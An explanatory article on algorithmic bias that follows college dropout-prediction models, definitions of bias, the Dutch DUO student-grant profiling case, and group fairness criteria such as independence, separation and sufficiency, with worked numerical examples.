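# Bias in AI systems: what it means and how it enters training

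## How a predictive model is trained and tested

Bias in an AI system means that the system systematically and unfairly treats some groups of people worse than others. It can arise wherever organisations use software to sort people, as lenders, employers, hospitals, courts and colleges now do. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) begins with two much-discussed cases: face-analysis software that performed significantly worse on dark-skinned women, and a criminal-justice tool that was more likely to wrongly rate black defendants as high-risk. Explaining such cases requires knowing something about how developers build these systems, and the main steps are similar whatever the system predicts.

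The running example is an early-warning system, a model that predicts which college students will drop out so that staff can step in. Two studies show what building one involves. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) used records from a large public university in the United States. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used records from a public college in Ontario and built a research replica of the kind of system the college had bought.

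### From student records to a fitted model

Developers must first decide what to predict, and "dropping out" can be defined in several ways. Yu and colleagues counted students as dropouts if they did not return in the autumn after they first enrolled. Graduation is the other standard measure in US national reports, but their data covered too few years to show whether every cohort had graduated. The Ontario college uses a broader definition. It counts students as successful only if they complete their programme within the permitted time, so it groups students who transfer elsewhere with those who fail.

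The American data covered 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 online. The Ontario college supplied 875,697 records covering 15 years, with one record per student per semester. McConvey and colleagues kept only first-semester records with a known outcome, which left 168,550.

Developers choose the input variables, or features, from these records. Features are the facts about each student that the model may use. Yu and colleagues constructed 58 of them, including school grades, admission test scores, part-time status and first-term marks. The Ontario replica used 46, all available at enrolment, because the college wants risk scores before any marks exist. That meant deleting columns such as end-of-term results. A model trained with those columns will appear accurate on old records but fail in September, when they are still blank.

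Predictions become more accurate as more data comes in. Berens, Schneider and colleagues (2019), in *Early Detection of Students at Risk*, built a system for German universities that correctly classified 79% of students at a state university after one semester and 90% after four, though by then some of the students it was meant to help will have left. Early behaviour can also be informative. *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (2026) found that clicks in the first four weeks of an online course, and the number of weeks in which a student was active, predicted dropout better than demographic background or earlier qualifications. These findings don't show what causes students to leave. *Early Academic Capital as the Causal Origin of Dropout* (2026) argues against reading predictive models as explanations, because a variable can predict dropout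 very well even if changing it would not keep students enrolled.

Each past student's record also needs a label, the recorded answer that the model learns to predict. Here the label is 1 if the student dropped out and 0 if not.

The model is a formula that uses adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn a student's input variables into a risk score between 0 and 1. It may be a simple weighted sum (logistic regression) or a large collection of small decision trees. Yu and colleagues tried both and found that their results differed by less than one percentage point on every measure. Fitting, or training, the model means searching for the parameters that minimize the average error on past records.

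Developers define error with a loss function, which assigns a penalty to each prediction. A common penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For a student who dropped out, the penalty is about 0.11 if the model gave dropping out a probability of 0.9, and about 2.30 if it gave a probability of 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average penalty across all students.

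### Why the average favours the larger group

Every student counts equally in that average, so a group counts in proportion to its size. With two groups, the quantity that training minimises is:

average error = (share of group 1 × error in group 1) + (share of group 2 × error in group 2)

Suppose group 1 makes up 90% of the records and group 2 the other 10%. If a change to the model cuts group 1's error by 2 percentage points and raises group 2's by 10, the average error changes by 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8 points. Training keeps the change because it lowers the average error.

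*Fairness in Prediction and Allocation* (Morgenstern and Roth, 2021) gives an extreme, simplified example. Two thirds of a population belong to a majority and one third to a minority, and the model predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a single yes-or-no variable. The variable always matches the outcome in the majority and is always the opposite in the minority. The most accurate single rule is to predict that the outcome matches the variable. This rule is right for everyone in the majority and wrong for everyone in the minority, so it is wrong for one third of the population. The reverse rule would be wrong for two thirds.

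Their more realistic case concerns college admissions. The number of advanced science courses an applicant has taken may be a good sign of talent at a wealthy suburban school that offers many of them. At a poor city school that offers none, no student has taken any, talented or not. If suburban applicants are the majority, a single model that minimises overall error will count the lack of such courses against every applicant.

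Both examples work only if the variables relate to the outcome differently in the two groups and a single rule is applied to everyone. Where the same pattern holds in both groups, a model that fits the majority also fits the minority. Differing patterns are fairly common in practice, however. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, give the example of speech recognisers, which have high overall accuracy but make many more errors on minority accents. They attribute the gap to training on average loss.

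The same arithmetic applies to outcomes. Only 16.9% of the American university's campus students dropped out, so a model can score well on average by being right about the students who stay. Yu and colleagues countered this by weighting each record in inverse proportion to how common its outcome was. McConvey and colleagues added synthetic examples of the rarer outcome to their training data. Neither method gives people extra weight for belonging to a small group.

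### Testing and setting a threshold

A model can fit its training records closely and still predict badly, because some of the patterns it has learned occur in those records only by chance. Developers therefore hold back part of the data from training. In Suresh and Guttag's example, a lender with 1,000 records might use 600 for training, 100 for comparing versions of the model (the validation set) and 300 for a final test. The developers don't look at the test records until they have chosen a version, because otherwise the test would no longer measure how well the model predicts for new people.

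Yu and colleagues split their data by year instead of at random, training on earlier cohorts and testing on the students who entered in autumn 2018. This is closer to real use, since a college has to make predictions about current students using data from past ones.

The model's output is still only a score. To get a list of names, someone has to set a threshold above which a student is flagged as likely to drop out. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in the chapter *Classification* of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, show that if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, a threshold of one half minimizes the expected harm. If one is more harmful, the threshold changes. Let F be the harm of flagging a student who would have stayed and M the harm of missing one who leaves. For a student whose risk of dropping out is p, flagging has the lower expected harm when (1 − p) × F is less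 than p × M, that is, when p is above F / (F + M). A college that thinks a miss is four times as bad as a needless flag should flag every student whose risk is above 20%.

In practice, few colleges can assign numbers to F and M. Yu and colleagues set their threshold so that the share of students they flagged would match the dropout rate in past years. A college could also count its advisers' free appointments and flag that many students, starting with the highest scores.

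### Counting right and wrong predictions

Suppose a college tests its model on two groups of 1,000 students each. In group A, 400 students drop out, and the model flags 320 of them, along with 80 students who stay. In group B, 200 students drop out, and the model flags 160 of them, along with 40 who stay.

| Group A | Dropped out | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 520 | 600 |
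| Total | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |

| Group B | Dropped out | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

A flag is called a "positive" prediction, even though it predicts a bad outcome. In group A, the 80 flagged students who stayed are false positives, and the 80 unflagged students who left are false negatives. A group's base rate is the share of its members for whom the outcome actually occurs, which is 40% in group A and 20% in group B.

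Raw counts are hard to compare between groups with different base rates, so researchers turn them into rates. The false positive rate is the share of *students who stayed* whom the model flagged. The false negative rate is the share of *students who dropped out* whom it missed. Precision is the share of *flagged students* who did drop out.

| Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 80 of 600 = 13.3% | 40 of 800 = 5% |
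| False negative rate | 80 of 400 = 20% | 40 of 200 = 20% |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 320 of 400 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| Accuracy (share of all predictions that are correct) | 840 of 1,000 = 84% | 920 of 1,000 = 92% |

The first and third rows are easy to confuse. In group A, 80 of the 400 flags are wrong, or one in five, but the false positive rate is 13.3% because it is calculated by dividing those 80 mistaken flags by the 600 students who stayed. The groups have different false positive rates but the same false negative rate and precision, and the next sections discuss how to interpret that.

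Accuracy is the most familiar of these measures and often the least helpful. A model that never flagged anyone would be right about 80% of group B. In a study of real students by Yu and colleagues, the main model was 83.9% accurate for those on campus, but predicting that nobody would drop out would have been 83.1% accurate. The model did identify 54.1% of the campus dropouts, while predicting no dropouts would identify none. For online students, who drop out much more often, the model was 75.8% accurate, against a baseline of 59.3%.

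### The ROC curve and the area under it

All the figures in the tables depend on the threshold. With a lower threshold, the model catches more of the students who will leave but also flags more of those who will stay. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold. Its horizontal axis is the false positive rate, and its vertical axis is the true positive rate, the share of dropouts the model catches (100% minus the false negative rate). At the college's chosen threshold, both groups have a true positive rate of 80%, but the false positive rate is 13.3% for group A and 5% for group B. Each group's pair of rates is one point on the graph, and its points at all thresholds form its curve.

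Five students are enough to draw a small ROC curve, which compares the dropouts a model catches with the students it wrongly flags at each threshold. Two students dropped out, with risk scores of 0.7 and 0.4. Three stayed, with scores of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. At a threshold of 0.6, the model catches one dropout and wrongly flags nobody. At 0.45, it still catches one dropout but wrongly flags one student who stayed. At 0.3, it catches both dropouts and wrongly flags the same student. Lowering the threshold further only adds mistakes.

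The area under the curve, or AUC, summarizes all this in one number, the probability that a randomly chosen dropout has a higher score than a randomly chosen student who stayed. The five students make six such pairs, and the dropout has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.4 against 0.5), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUC is useful for comparing models before anyone has chosen a threshold. But it depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would not change it, even if a student with a 60% chance of leaving then scored 30%.

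### Putting the model to use

In the Ontario setting, an adviser's dashboard lists the students the model has flagged. McConvey and colleagues describe a composite case in which an adviser has forty students on the list and spends a month arranging meetings, tutoring and financial advice for them. Students who are not on the list hear nothing unless they ask.

Using a model can also change the outcome it predicts. As Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note, a warning may lead to help that makes dropping out less likely. If the help works and the student stays, the correct warning is recorded as a false positive. The Ontario college had run support programmes, but McConvey and colleagues had no records of which students received help, so the label "successful" may cover both students who were never at risk and students who succeeded because they got help. New students may also differ from earlier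 ones, in which case the test results may not hold.

### How developers make a language model

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, go through similar steps on a far larger scale. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge collection of text, so the text itself supplies the labels and the training again reduces an average error. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of openly documented models, this stage used 15.1 trillion tokens, and a further stage used about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), the resulting base model tends to treat an instruction as text to complete. Developers therefore train it next on examples of good answers. Many then tune it on human preferences. People rank alternative answers, a second model (the reward model) learns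 to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the language model's parameters to favor answers that the reward model scores highly. The choice of people matters, and Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, notes that OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early model of this type, relied on about 40 mostly English-speaking labelers. Developers now also use automatic checks as rewards, such as whether an agent completed its task. They test the model throughout this process and up to release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 has more than 190 pages, most of them about tests, including a question-answering benchmark for bias.

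## What makes a system biased: systematic and unfair treatment

In the worked example, among students who stayed at the college, the model wrongly flagged a larger share of group A than of group B. That difference is a fact about the model's performance. Calling it bias adds a judgement that it is wrong, and whether that judgement is sound depends on what "bias" means.

### Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition

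Much of the later discussion goes back to *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), by Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum. In its broadest sense, they observed, "bias" just means a slant, so a shopper who passes over bruised fruit has a bias that nobody objects to. They reserved the word for computer systems that "systematically and unfairly discriminate against individuals or groups of individuals in favor of others". Baker and Hawn, in *Algorithmic Bias in Education*, a review of research on educational software, see this definition as an early version of the distinction researchers now draw between statistical error and unfair treatment.

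A system is biased only if its treatment of people is both systematic and unfair. Friedman and Nissenbaum gave an example of a system that fails each condition. To illustrate the first, they imagined an automated credit adviser, a program that helps a lender decide whom to lend to. A random glitch changes the credit record of an applicant who happens to have an ethnic surname. This unfairly lowers the applicant's rating. But the glitch could have hit anybody, and a second glitch would be no more likely to hit the same applicant or others of the same ethnicity. Friedman and Nissenbaum concluded that this system is prone to error but not biased.

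Unfair treatment is systematic if the process would keep treating the same kinds of people unfairly when run again. A single decision can't show this, however unfair it is, so identifying bias requires looking at either a series of decisions or the rule that produced them. For example, a glitch that affected only names with accented letters would be systematic even though nobody planned it, because it would keep affecting the same kinds of people.

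Friedman and Nissenbaum use an example from the 1991 Gulf War to show that bias must be unfair as well as systematic. American Patriot batteries used an internal clock to predict the path of incoming Scud missiles, and the predictions became less accurate the longer a battery ran without a restart. Friedman and Nissenbaum traced the deaths of at least 28 Americans at Dhahran to this error. Although the error was systematic and deadly, they did not call it bias because it did not involve treating some people unfairly compared with others.

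To be biased, a system must also treat people unfairly. If the credit adviser turns down people who consistently fail to pay their bills, it systematically treats them worse than other applicants, but a lender has good reason to avoid them. Marking down people with ethnic surnames is unfair because a surname has no bearing on whether someone will repay. Friedman and Nissenbaum concluded from such cases that a system discriminates unfairly when it denies people a good or opportunity, or gives them a bad outcome, on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds.

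*Fuck the Algorithm* (Stinson, 2022) applies this account to a real case. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classes in alphabetical order. The boards were slow to hire enough teachers for the classes at the end of the alphabet, so children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, started school two weeks late. Stinson also describes invigilating a university exam in a hall where all but one of about 80 students with Z surnames were Asian. That hall had the same desks, light and paper as the others. Alphabetical order sorted people by ethnicity in both cases, but it disadvantaged only the schoolchildren.

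### How much rests on "unreasonable"

Under this definition, whether treatment is unfair depends almost entirely on whether its grounds are "unreasonable or inappropriate", and Friedman and Nissenbaum gave no general rule for deciding that. Their two lending cases are easy because payment history is obviously relevant to a loan and a surname isn't. But suppose people with certain surnames had defaulted more often in a lender's records, because employers had long kept them in insecure jobs. The surname would then improve the lender's predictions. The lender and an applicant with a perfect payment record could both accept the definition and still disagree about whether using the surname is unfair. The lender might call it a reasonable ground, and the applicant might reply that other people's missed payments are an inappropriate reason to refuse a loan.

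Fazelpour and Danks (2021), in *Algorithmic bias*, use a model that predicts student success as their main example. They point out that members of a university will disagree about how much weight to give to keeping students enrolled, helping those least likely to succeed, making up for past inequalities and getting a good return on the money spent. People with different values can sometimes agree on one policy in ordinary politics, but Fazelpour and Danks argue that they can rarely agree on one model, because different values almost always mean training the model towards a different target.

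A list of forbidden grounds, such as race and sex, would be easier to apply, but it would miss the Toronto case because no such list includes the first letter of a surname. With an open-ended word like "unreasonable", people have to argue about the grounds in each case, which is slower but catches more unfair treatment.

Friedman and Nissenbaum did not make intent a condition of bias. Stinson separates where in a system bias arises from who, if anyone, is to blame for it. The Toronto boards do not seem to have foreseen the delay, and Stinson finds it hard to say whether they should have. That matters for blame, but the children with Z surnames lost the two weeks whether or not the boards were at fault.

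Whether an outcome is bad also depends on how an organisation uses the model. Fazelpour and Danks imagine a university that predicts student success, measured by first-year grades, in a place where minority students face extra obstacles that year. Those students lose out if the university uses the predictions to decide on admission or financial aid, but they may benefit if it uses the same code to decide who gets extra support. Similarly, when a dropout flag brings help, as at the Ontario college, a student can lose by being missed, whereas a college that used flags to turn applicants away would harm the people it flagged.

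### Other meanings of the word

Statisticians use "bias" for an error that leans in one direction on average:

statistical bias = average estimate − true value

Suppose a model predicts an average dropout risk of 35% for students when 30% of them drop out, and it overestimates by the same 5 points in every group. The model has a statistical bias, but that alone puts no group at a disadvantage. A model with no statistical bias can still put a group at a disadvantage, for example if it correctly predicts that graduates of underfunded schools will struggle and a college uses that prediction to keep them out.

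Statistical bias can be useful. Danks and London (2017) note in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems* that developers often choose a statistically biased method because its results vary less from one small sample to the next. They also describe a health system that wants to avoid repeating an unjust distribution of care. Its developers might deliberately introduce statistical bias by training a model on data that shows the distribution they want instead of the existing one.

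Suresh and Guttag use "bias" more broadly, for possible sources of harm anywhere in the building and use of a model. In their usage a bias can be a cause, such as a data set that leaves out part of the population, while Friedman and Nissenbaum use the word for what the finished system does to people. Friedman and Nissenbaum also sorted biased systems by whether the bias came from existing prejudice, technical faults or the way the system was used, but their definition does not depend on the origin.

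People also call a chatbot biased when its answers lean towards one political side, for example by describing one party's tax plans more warmly than another's. This slant may matter a great deal if the chatbot has enough users, but it is bias in Friedman and Nissenbaum's sense only if some people get worse treatment as a result. A chatbot that helped supporters of one party write to their representative but refused to help supporters of another would be a clear candidate.

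### Should "bias" be a neutral word?

Danks and London define bias in a morally neutral way, as deviation from a standard. The standard may be statistical, moral, legal or of some other kind, so the same thing can be biased by one standard and not by another. In the figures they used, 7.8% of American aerospace engineers and 97% of speech and language pathologists were women. Both professions show a statistical bias because their proportions of women differ from that of the general population. Whether either shows a moral bias depends on what the right standard is and on how the imbalance came about. Fazelpour and Danks use the same neutral definition, though most of their examples are morally troubling.

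According to Baker and Hawn, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook uses "bias" only for systematic statistical error and calls the social problem "demographic disparity" or "discrimination". This separates what someone has measured from what they think of it, so an analyst can report a disparity without accusing anybody and leave the question of whether it is unjust for later.

Under the neutral definition, however, any deviation from any standard is a bias, so listeners learn almost nothing from being told only that a system is biased, and most will hear an accusation anyway. Danks and London accept that the speaker must name the standard, but people often don't. The confusion is most harmful when someone changes the meaning halfway through an argument. For example, a developer might hear that a model treats black defendants unfairly and reply that every useful model has some bias. The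 developer is using the neutral meaning, which doesn't address the complaint about unfairness.

Any of these vocabularies works if people use it consistently. The moral sense of "bias" fits public usage best, and the technical meaning can still be called "statistical bias". The moral sense also requires anyone who uses the word to explain why the treatment is unfair.

### Saying what the harm is

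Researchers have often not explained why the bias they study is unfair. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) reviewed 146 papers about bias in systems that process written language. They found that 16% gave only a vague reason for studying bias, or none, and 32% had no apparent moral concern, often treating bias as a problem of system performance.

Papers also used the same term for different things. Some found "racial bias" in systems that associated African American names with unpleasant words. Others found it in filters that rated tweets as more offensive if they contained features of African American English. The first concerns how a system represents people in text, while the second affects people who are trying to write something, so a remedy for one might not help with the other.

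Blodgett and colleagues ask authors to state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom, and why. Take an early-warning system that misses a larger share of future dropouts among part-time students than among full-time ones. The harmful behaviour is failing to flag them, the harm is that no adviser calls, and the people harmed are part-time students who are about to leave. This might be harmful because they have as good a claim on the college's help as anyone else. Someone could dispute that reason, perhaps because many part-time students leave for a job they wanted, but stating it helps show where the disagreement lies.

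The review also divides harms into two kinds. In a harm of allocation, a system distributes resources or opportunities unfairly, as when advertising software shows some groups fewer housing or job adverts. In a harm of representation, a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or leaves it out, which can be harmful even if no one loses a job or other opportunity. Baker and Hawn give the example of online adverts containing the word "criminal", which appeared more often after searches for first names associated with black people.

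Harms of representation fit Friedman and Nissenbaum's account less easily, because nobody has handed out or withheld a good. They fit if being demeaned counts as a bad outcome in itself, and Blodgett and colleagues argue that it should. Researchers have often justified studying stereotypes by pointing to their possible effects on hiring, without measuring those effects. Of the 146 papers Blodgett and colleagues reviewed, thirty gave harms of allocation as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce them.

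### The Dutch student-grant checks

A Dutch scandal over student grants is a good test of the definition because the system used no data on ethnicity and did not learn from data. Students in the Netherlands receive a larger grant if they live away from their parents. Between 2012 and 2023, the Education Executive Agency (DUO), which pays the grants, used a risk profile to help choose which students to check for false claims about where they lived.

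The designers of this profile wrote its rules by hand, relying on experience and "common sense". It gave each student between 0 and 180 points based on age, distance from the parents' address and type of education, with younger students and those living closer to their parents scoring higher. Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* (2024) lists the weights for education: 1.2 for the two lowest levels of vocational training, 1.1 for the next two, 1.0 for higher professional education and 0.8 for university. DUO staff then went through the list of students, starting with those rated riskiest, and picked who would get a home visit.

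These visits were unannounced, and inspectors could ask students to open cupboards and show their clothes. DUO only had to make it plausible that a student did not live at the registered address, and did not have to prove that the student lived with their parents. Students who failed the check had to repay about 2,000 euros for each year and could also receive a fine.

In June 2023, journalists reported that 367 of 376 students whom lawyers had represented against DUO had a migration background. However, students who hire a lawyer may not be typical of those whom DUO checked. Erasmus Magazine's *Discrimination by DUO even worse than thought* (2024) explains that investigators at first had no hard figures on students' origins and relied on surnames and estimates. Better evidence came in May 2024, when the national statistics office supplied group-level data on more than 300,000 grant recipients.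 The non-profit Algorithm Audit analysed these data in *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), a supplement to its earlier report on preventing bias. The supplement's main results compare students of non-European migration background with students of Dutch origin, using data from 2014.

| What happened to the student | Rate compared with students of Dutch origin |
|---|---|
| The profile rated them high risk | 2.0 times |
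| Staff picked them for a home visit | 6.2 times |
| They had a visit that found no misuse | 3.0 times |

Education and distance explain how a profile without ethnicity could do this. In *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm*, Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) show that vocational students, and students living within 10 km of their parents, were more likely than others to have a non-European migration background. The two criteria therefore acted as proxies, or stand-ins, for migration background. Age on its own did not, because the profile gave more points to younger students, and older students were more likely to have such a background.

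Holstege and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could have found the problem without any data on origin. They had a program divide the 2014 students into clusters, using only the three criteria and the profile's ratings. In one cluster the profile had rated 50% of students high risk, against 19% and 3% in the other two. The researchers then used the group-level statistics to estimate that 41% of that cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 17% and 10% in the others. The program could only identify a group that the profile treated differently, so people still had to work out who was in it and whether the treatment was justified.

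The table also shows that an assessment of the software alone would have missed most of the problem. Among students with the same high-risk rating, staff were 5.5 times as likely to select those of non-European background for a check. Algorithm Audit did not investigate how this disparity arose. It found no sign that individual officials were prejudiced, and suggested that the working instructions may have contributed, for example by exempting student housing from visits.

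The treatment was clearly systematic, since DUO applied the same profile year after year. An unannounced inspection is also a bad outcome, even for a student whom it clears. Whether the treatment was unfair is harder to say, because DUO's criteria were not absurd. A student registered one street away from their parents may well be more likely to live at home, so distance is somewhat relevant, unlike a surname in a loan decision.

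Under European law, a rule that looks neutral but puts one ethnic group at a particular disadvantage is indirect discrimination, unless it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Using ethnicity itself would be direct discrimination. Preventing false claims is a legitimate aim, but Amnesty International found that DUO had never substantiated or evaluated its profile, so it had little evidence that the means were appropriate. The Dutch data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria and declared DUO's processing of the data unlawful, according to the Dutch technology publication Computable. Amnesty International agreed with the result but complained that the authority had not carried out the full legal test for justification.

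Algorithm Audit's figures are weak evidence that DUO's profile led it to check the right students. If the 6.2 and the 3.0 are both rates among all grant recipients, a visit to a student of non-European background was about half as likely to end with no misuse found. But DUO had not chosen the students at random, and its findings of misuse rested on a low standard of proof. Algorithm Audit could not examine whether the visits themselves were biased, and DUO's random sample was too small to show whether one group misused the grant more than another. Algorithm Audit attributed the large number of misuse findings among students of non-European background mostly to excessive checking.

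On this evidence, DUO's selection process meets the definition. It was unfair because DUO imposed intrusive checks far more often on one group for over ten years without testing whether its reasons for doing so were good. The disparity alone would not have made it unfair. A profile that DUO had checked against a large random sample would have been easier to defend, though people could still have argued that the gain in detection did not justify the burden on innocent students.

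The profile also gave vocational students extra points, directly rather than through a proxy, which Amnesty International considers discrimination by social and economic status. The government's apology in 2024 covered only students of non-European background. The minister later announced that DUO would reverse all decisions based on the profile, and the government set aside 61 million euros for compensation. Advalvas' *Stop met DUO-achtige opsporing van fraude* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism named DUO in its final report and advised the government to stop all data-driven profiling in its services.

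### Definitions in standards and law

Official bodies are divided between the neutral and the moral sense too. In a 2021 technical report on bias in AI, the international standards organisations ISO and IEC define it neutrally, as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups compared with others. The American standards agency NIST refers to managing "harmful bias" in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023), and notes that bias can occur without prejudice or any intent to discriminate. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not give a general definition of bias. It requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could endanger health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law already prohibits. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission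 proposed a delay. Amnesty International thought it unclear whether a hand-written profile like DUO's would count as an "AI system" under the Act. American law has no single rule on AI bias, but it has long recognised disparate impact, which resembles indirect discrimination. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, an employer may be liable for a practice that falls more heavily on one race or sex, unless the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An executive order of April 2025 told federal agencies to give such cases low priority, but it cannot repeal the statute. States also make their own rules. An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026 forbids employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, even unintentionally.

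## Measuring bias as a gap in performance between groups

Showing that the Dutch grant checks were unfair took several investigations and data from the national statistics office. Researchers who study educational software usually use a narrower definition of bias that they can apply to a single model. Baker and Hawn count a model as biased when its performance is "substantially better or worse" across groups that do not overlap. They chose this definition because published studies in education had mostly measured bias that way. They apply it only to the model, not to the design of the course or software around it.

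Anyone with the right records can check for a performance gap between groups. Baker, Hawn and Lee, in a 2023 chapter for the OECD, describe two steps: identify each student's group, then calculate the model's performance for each group. The calculation is easy, but identifying the groups is often harder because a college may never have recorded them, and privacy rules may stop it from doing so. A gap also has practical consequences for students. If a dropout model misses more of one group's dropouts, more students in that group go without help. If it wrongly flags more of the group's students, more of them are sent help they don't need, which at best wastes their time.

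Under this definition, a model can be biased without treating anyone unfairly. As Baker and colleagues note, a difference in performance may or may not harm anyone, depending on how people use the results. If a college uses a dropout model only to forecast how many classrooms it will need, no student gains or loses from being misjudged. "Performance gap" is therefore a more exact name than "bias" for what these researchers measure. The definition also excludes harms of representation. A tutoring program could estimate every group's knowledge equally well and still set word problems in which all the engineers are men.

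Finding no gap does not settle whether a system is fair either. In *Testing discrimination in practice*, a later chapter of their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan argue that no single criterion is both necessary and sufficient for fairness, and that passing a test does not certify a system as fair. Sometimes nobody can measure the gap. DUO, for example, had no reliable record of which students had misused the grant, so nobody could have compared its profile's error rates between groups.

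### What could be equal

"Performance" can mean many things, and researchers have proposed dozens of criteria for comparing it between groups. In *Classification*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort these criteria into three families, called independence, separation and sufficiency. In the formulas below, A is a student's group, Y is the actual outcome (1 for dropping out) and Ŷ is the prediction (1 for a flag). P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the model flags.

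Independence means equal rates of flagging:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

This criterion ignores what happened to the students. That can be useful if nobody trusts the recorded outcomes, or if the law requires a college to admit groups in equal proportion. But when base rates differ, even a model that predicted every dropout perfectly would fail it. *Evaluating the Fairness of Predictive Student Models Through Slicing Analysis* (Gardner, Brooks and Baker, 2019) gives the example of online data science courses in which women dropped out more often than men. A model that had to flag men and women at the same rate could not reflect this difference, so it would be less useful for directing help to the women who needed it. A model can also meet the criterion while treating one group carelessly. The textbook describes a hypothetical company that hires from two groups at the same rate but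 selects carefully from only one of them. Employees from the other group then do worse on average, which gives their group a bad record.

Separation means equal error rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = a) = P(Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1, A = b)

The upper line compares false positive rates and the lower line false negative rates. Some researchers require only one of the two to be equal. Which one matters more depends on what a positive prediction leads to. In hiring it usually means a job offer, so a false negative is a lost opportunity. In lending, "positive" often means a predicted default, so a false positive can lead a lender to refuse someone a loan.

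Sufficiency means that a prediction has the same meaning in every group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = b)

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A = b)

If this holds, an adviser who sees a flag, or sees that there is none, learns nothing more about a student's risk from knowing the student's group. The condition on flagged students alone, which is equal precision, also has the name predictive parity. The model from the worked example has the following results:

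| Family | Measure | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Share of all students flagged | 40% | 20% |
| Separation | Share of those who stayed whom the model flagged | 13.3% | 5% |
| Separation | Share of dropouts whom the model missed | 20% | 20% |
| Sufficiency | Share of flagged students who dropped out | 80% | 80% |
| Sufficiency | Share of unflagged students who dropped out | 13.3% | 5% |

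The figures 13.3% and 5% appear twice only because the example has as many flags as dropouts in each group. The model fails independence and meets half of separation and half of sufficiency. Only two of the five rows show equal figures across groups, so whether the model looks fair depends on which rows someone quotes.

For risk scores, sufficiency means that students with the same score drop out at the same rate whatever their group. Calibration by group adds that this rate must match the score, so that of the students who score 30%, 30% drop out in each group:

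P(Y = 1 | R = r, A = a) = r, for every score r and every group a

The difference between the two is small. If 40% of the students who scored 0.3 in each group dropped out, the college could relabel that score as 0.4. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that ordinary training often produces nearly calibrated scores, provided the model can detect group membership from its inputs. They trained a model to predict income from census data for California, Texas and Florida, and its scores were close to calibrated for the three largest racial groups.

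Chouldechova (2017) points out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score does not guarantee equal precision once a college sets a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50%, and every flagged student in one group has a score of 90% while every flagged student in the other has a score of 60%. Even if both sets of scores are perfectly calibrated, 10% of the flags will be wrong in one group and 40% in the other. Calibration also says little about how well a model tells students apart. Giving everyone in group A a score of 40% and everyone in group B a score of 20% would be calibrated by group, but it would not help an adviser tell which students within a group are at higher risk.

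Two other approaches do not compare group rates. Similarity-based definitions require a model to treat similar individuals similarly. Somebody then has to decide how to measure similarity, for example whether a student with good marks from a poorly funded school resembles one with the same marks from a wealthy school. Gardner and colleagues consider this no easier than defining fairness itself. Under causal definitions, a prediction is unfair if it would have been different had the student belonged to another group. Testing this requires a model of how group membership affects everything else in the record, including schooling and marks, and people may disagree about that model too. Baker and Hawn add that researchers may struggle to find enough students who are alike in the relevant ways.

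### Why the measures conflict

The groups in the worked example have different false positive rates because their base rates differ. For each group, let p be the base rate, N the size, FNR the false negative rate, FPR the false positive rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) the precision.

The group has p × N dropouts, and the model catches p × N × (1 − FNR) of them. These correct flags make up a share PPV of all flags, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct ones multiplied by (1 − PPV) / PPV. Dividing the wrong flags by the (1 − p) × N students who stayed gives the false positive rate:

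FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

For group A, this is (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 13.3%. For group B, it is (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8 = 5%. Only the base rates differ between the groups, so they account for the whole gap.

Chouldechova used this equation to prove that if the base rates differ between two groups, a model with equal precision in both cannot also have equal false positive and false negative rates. The exception is a model whose flags are all correct, since its false positive rate is zero in both groups. The proof arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants, but it applies to any yes-or-no prediction.

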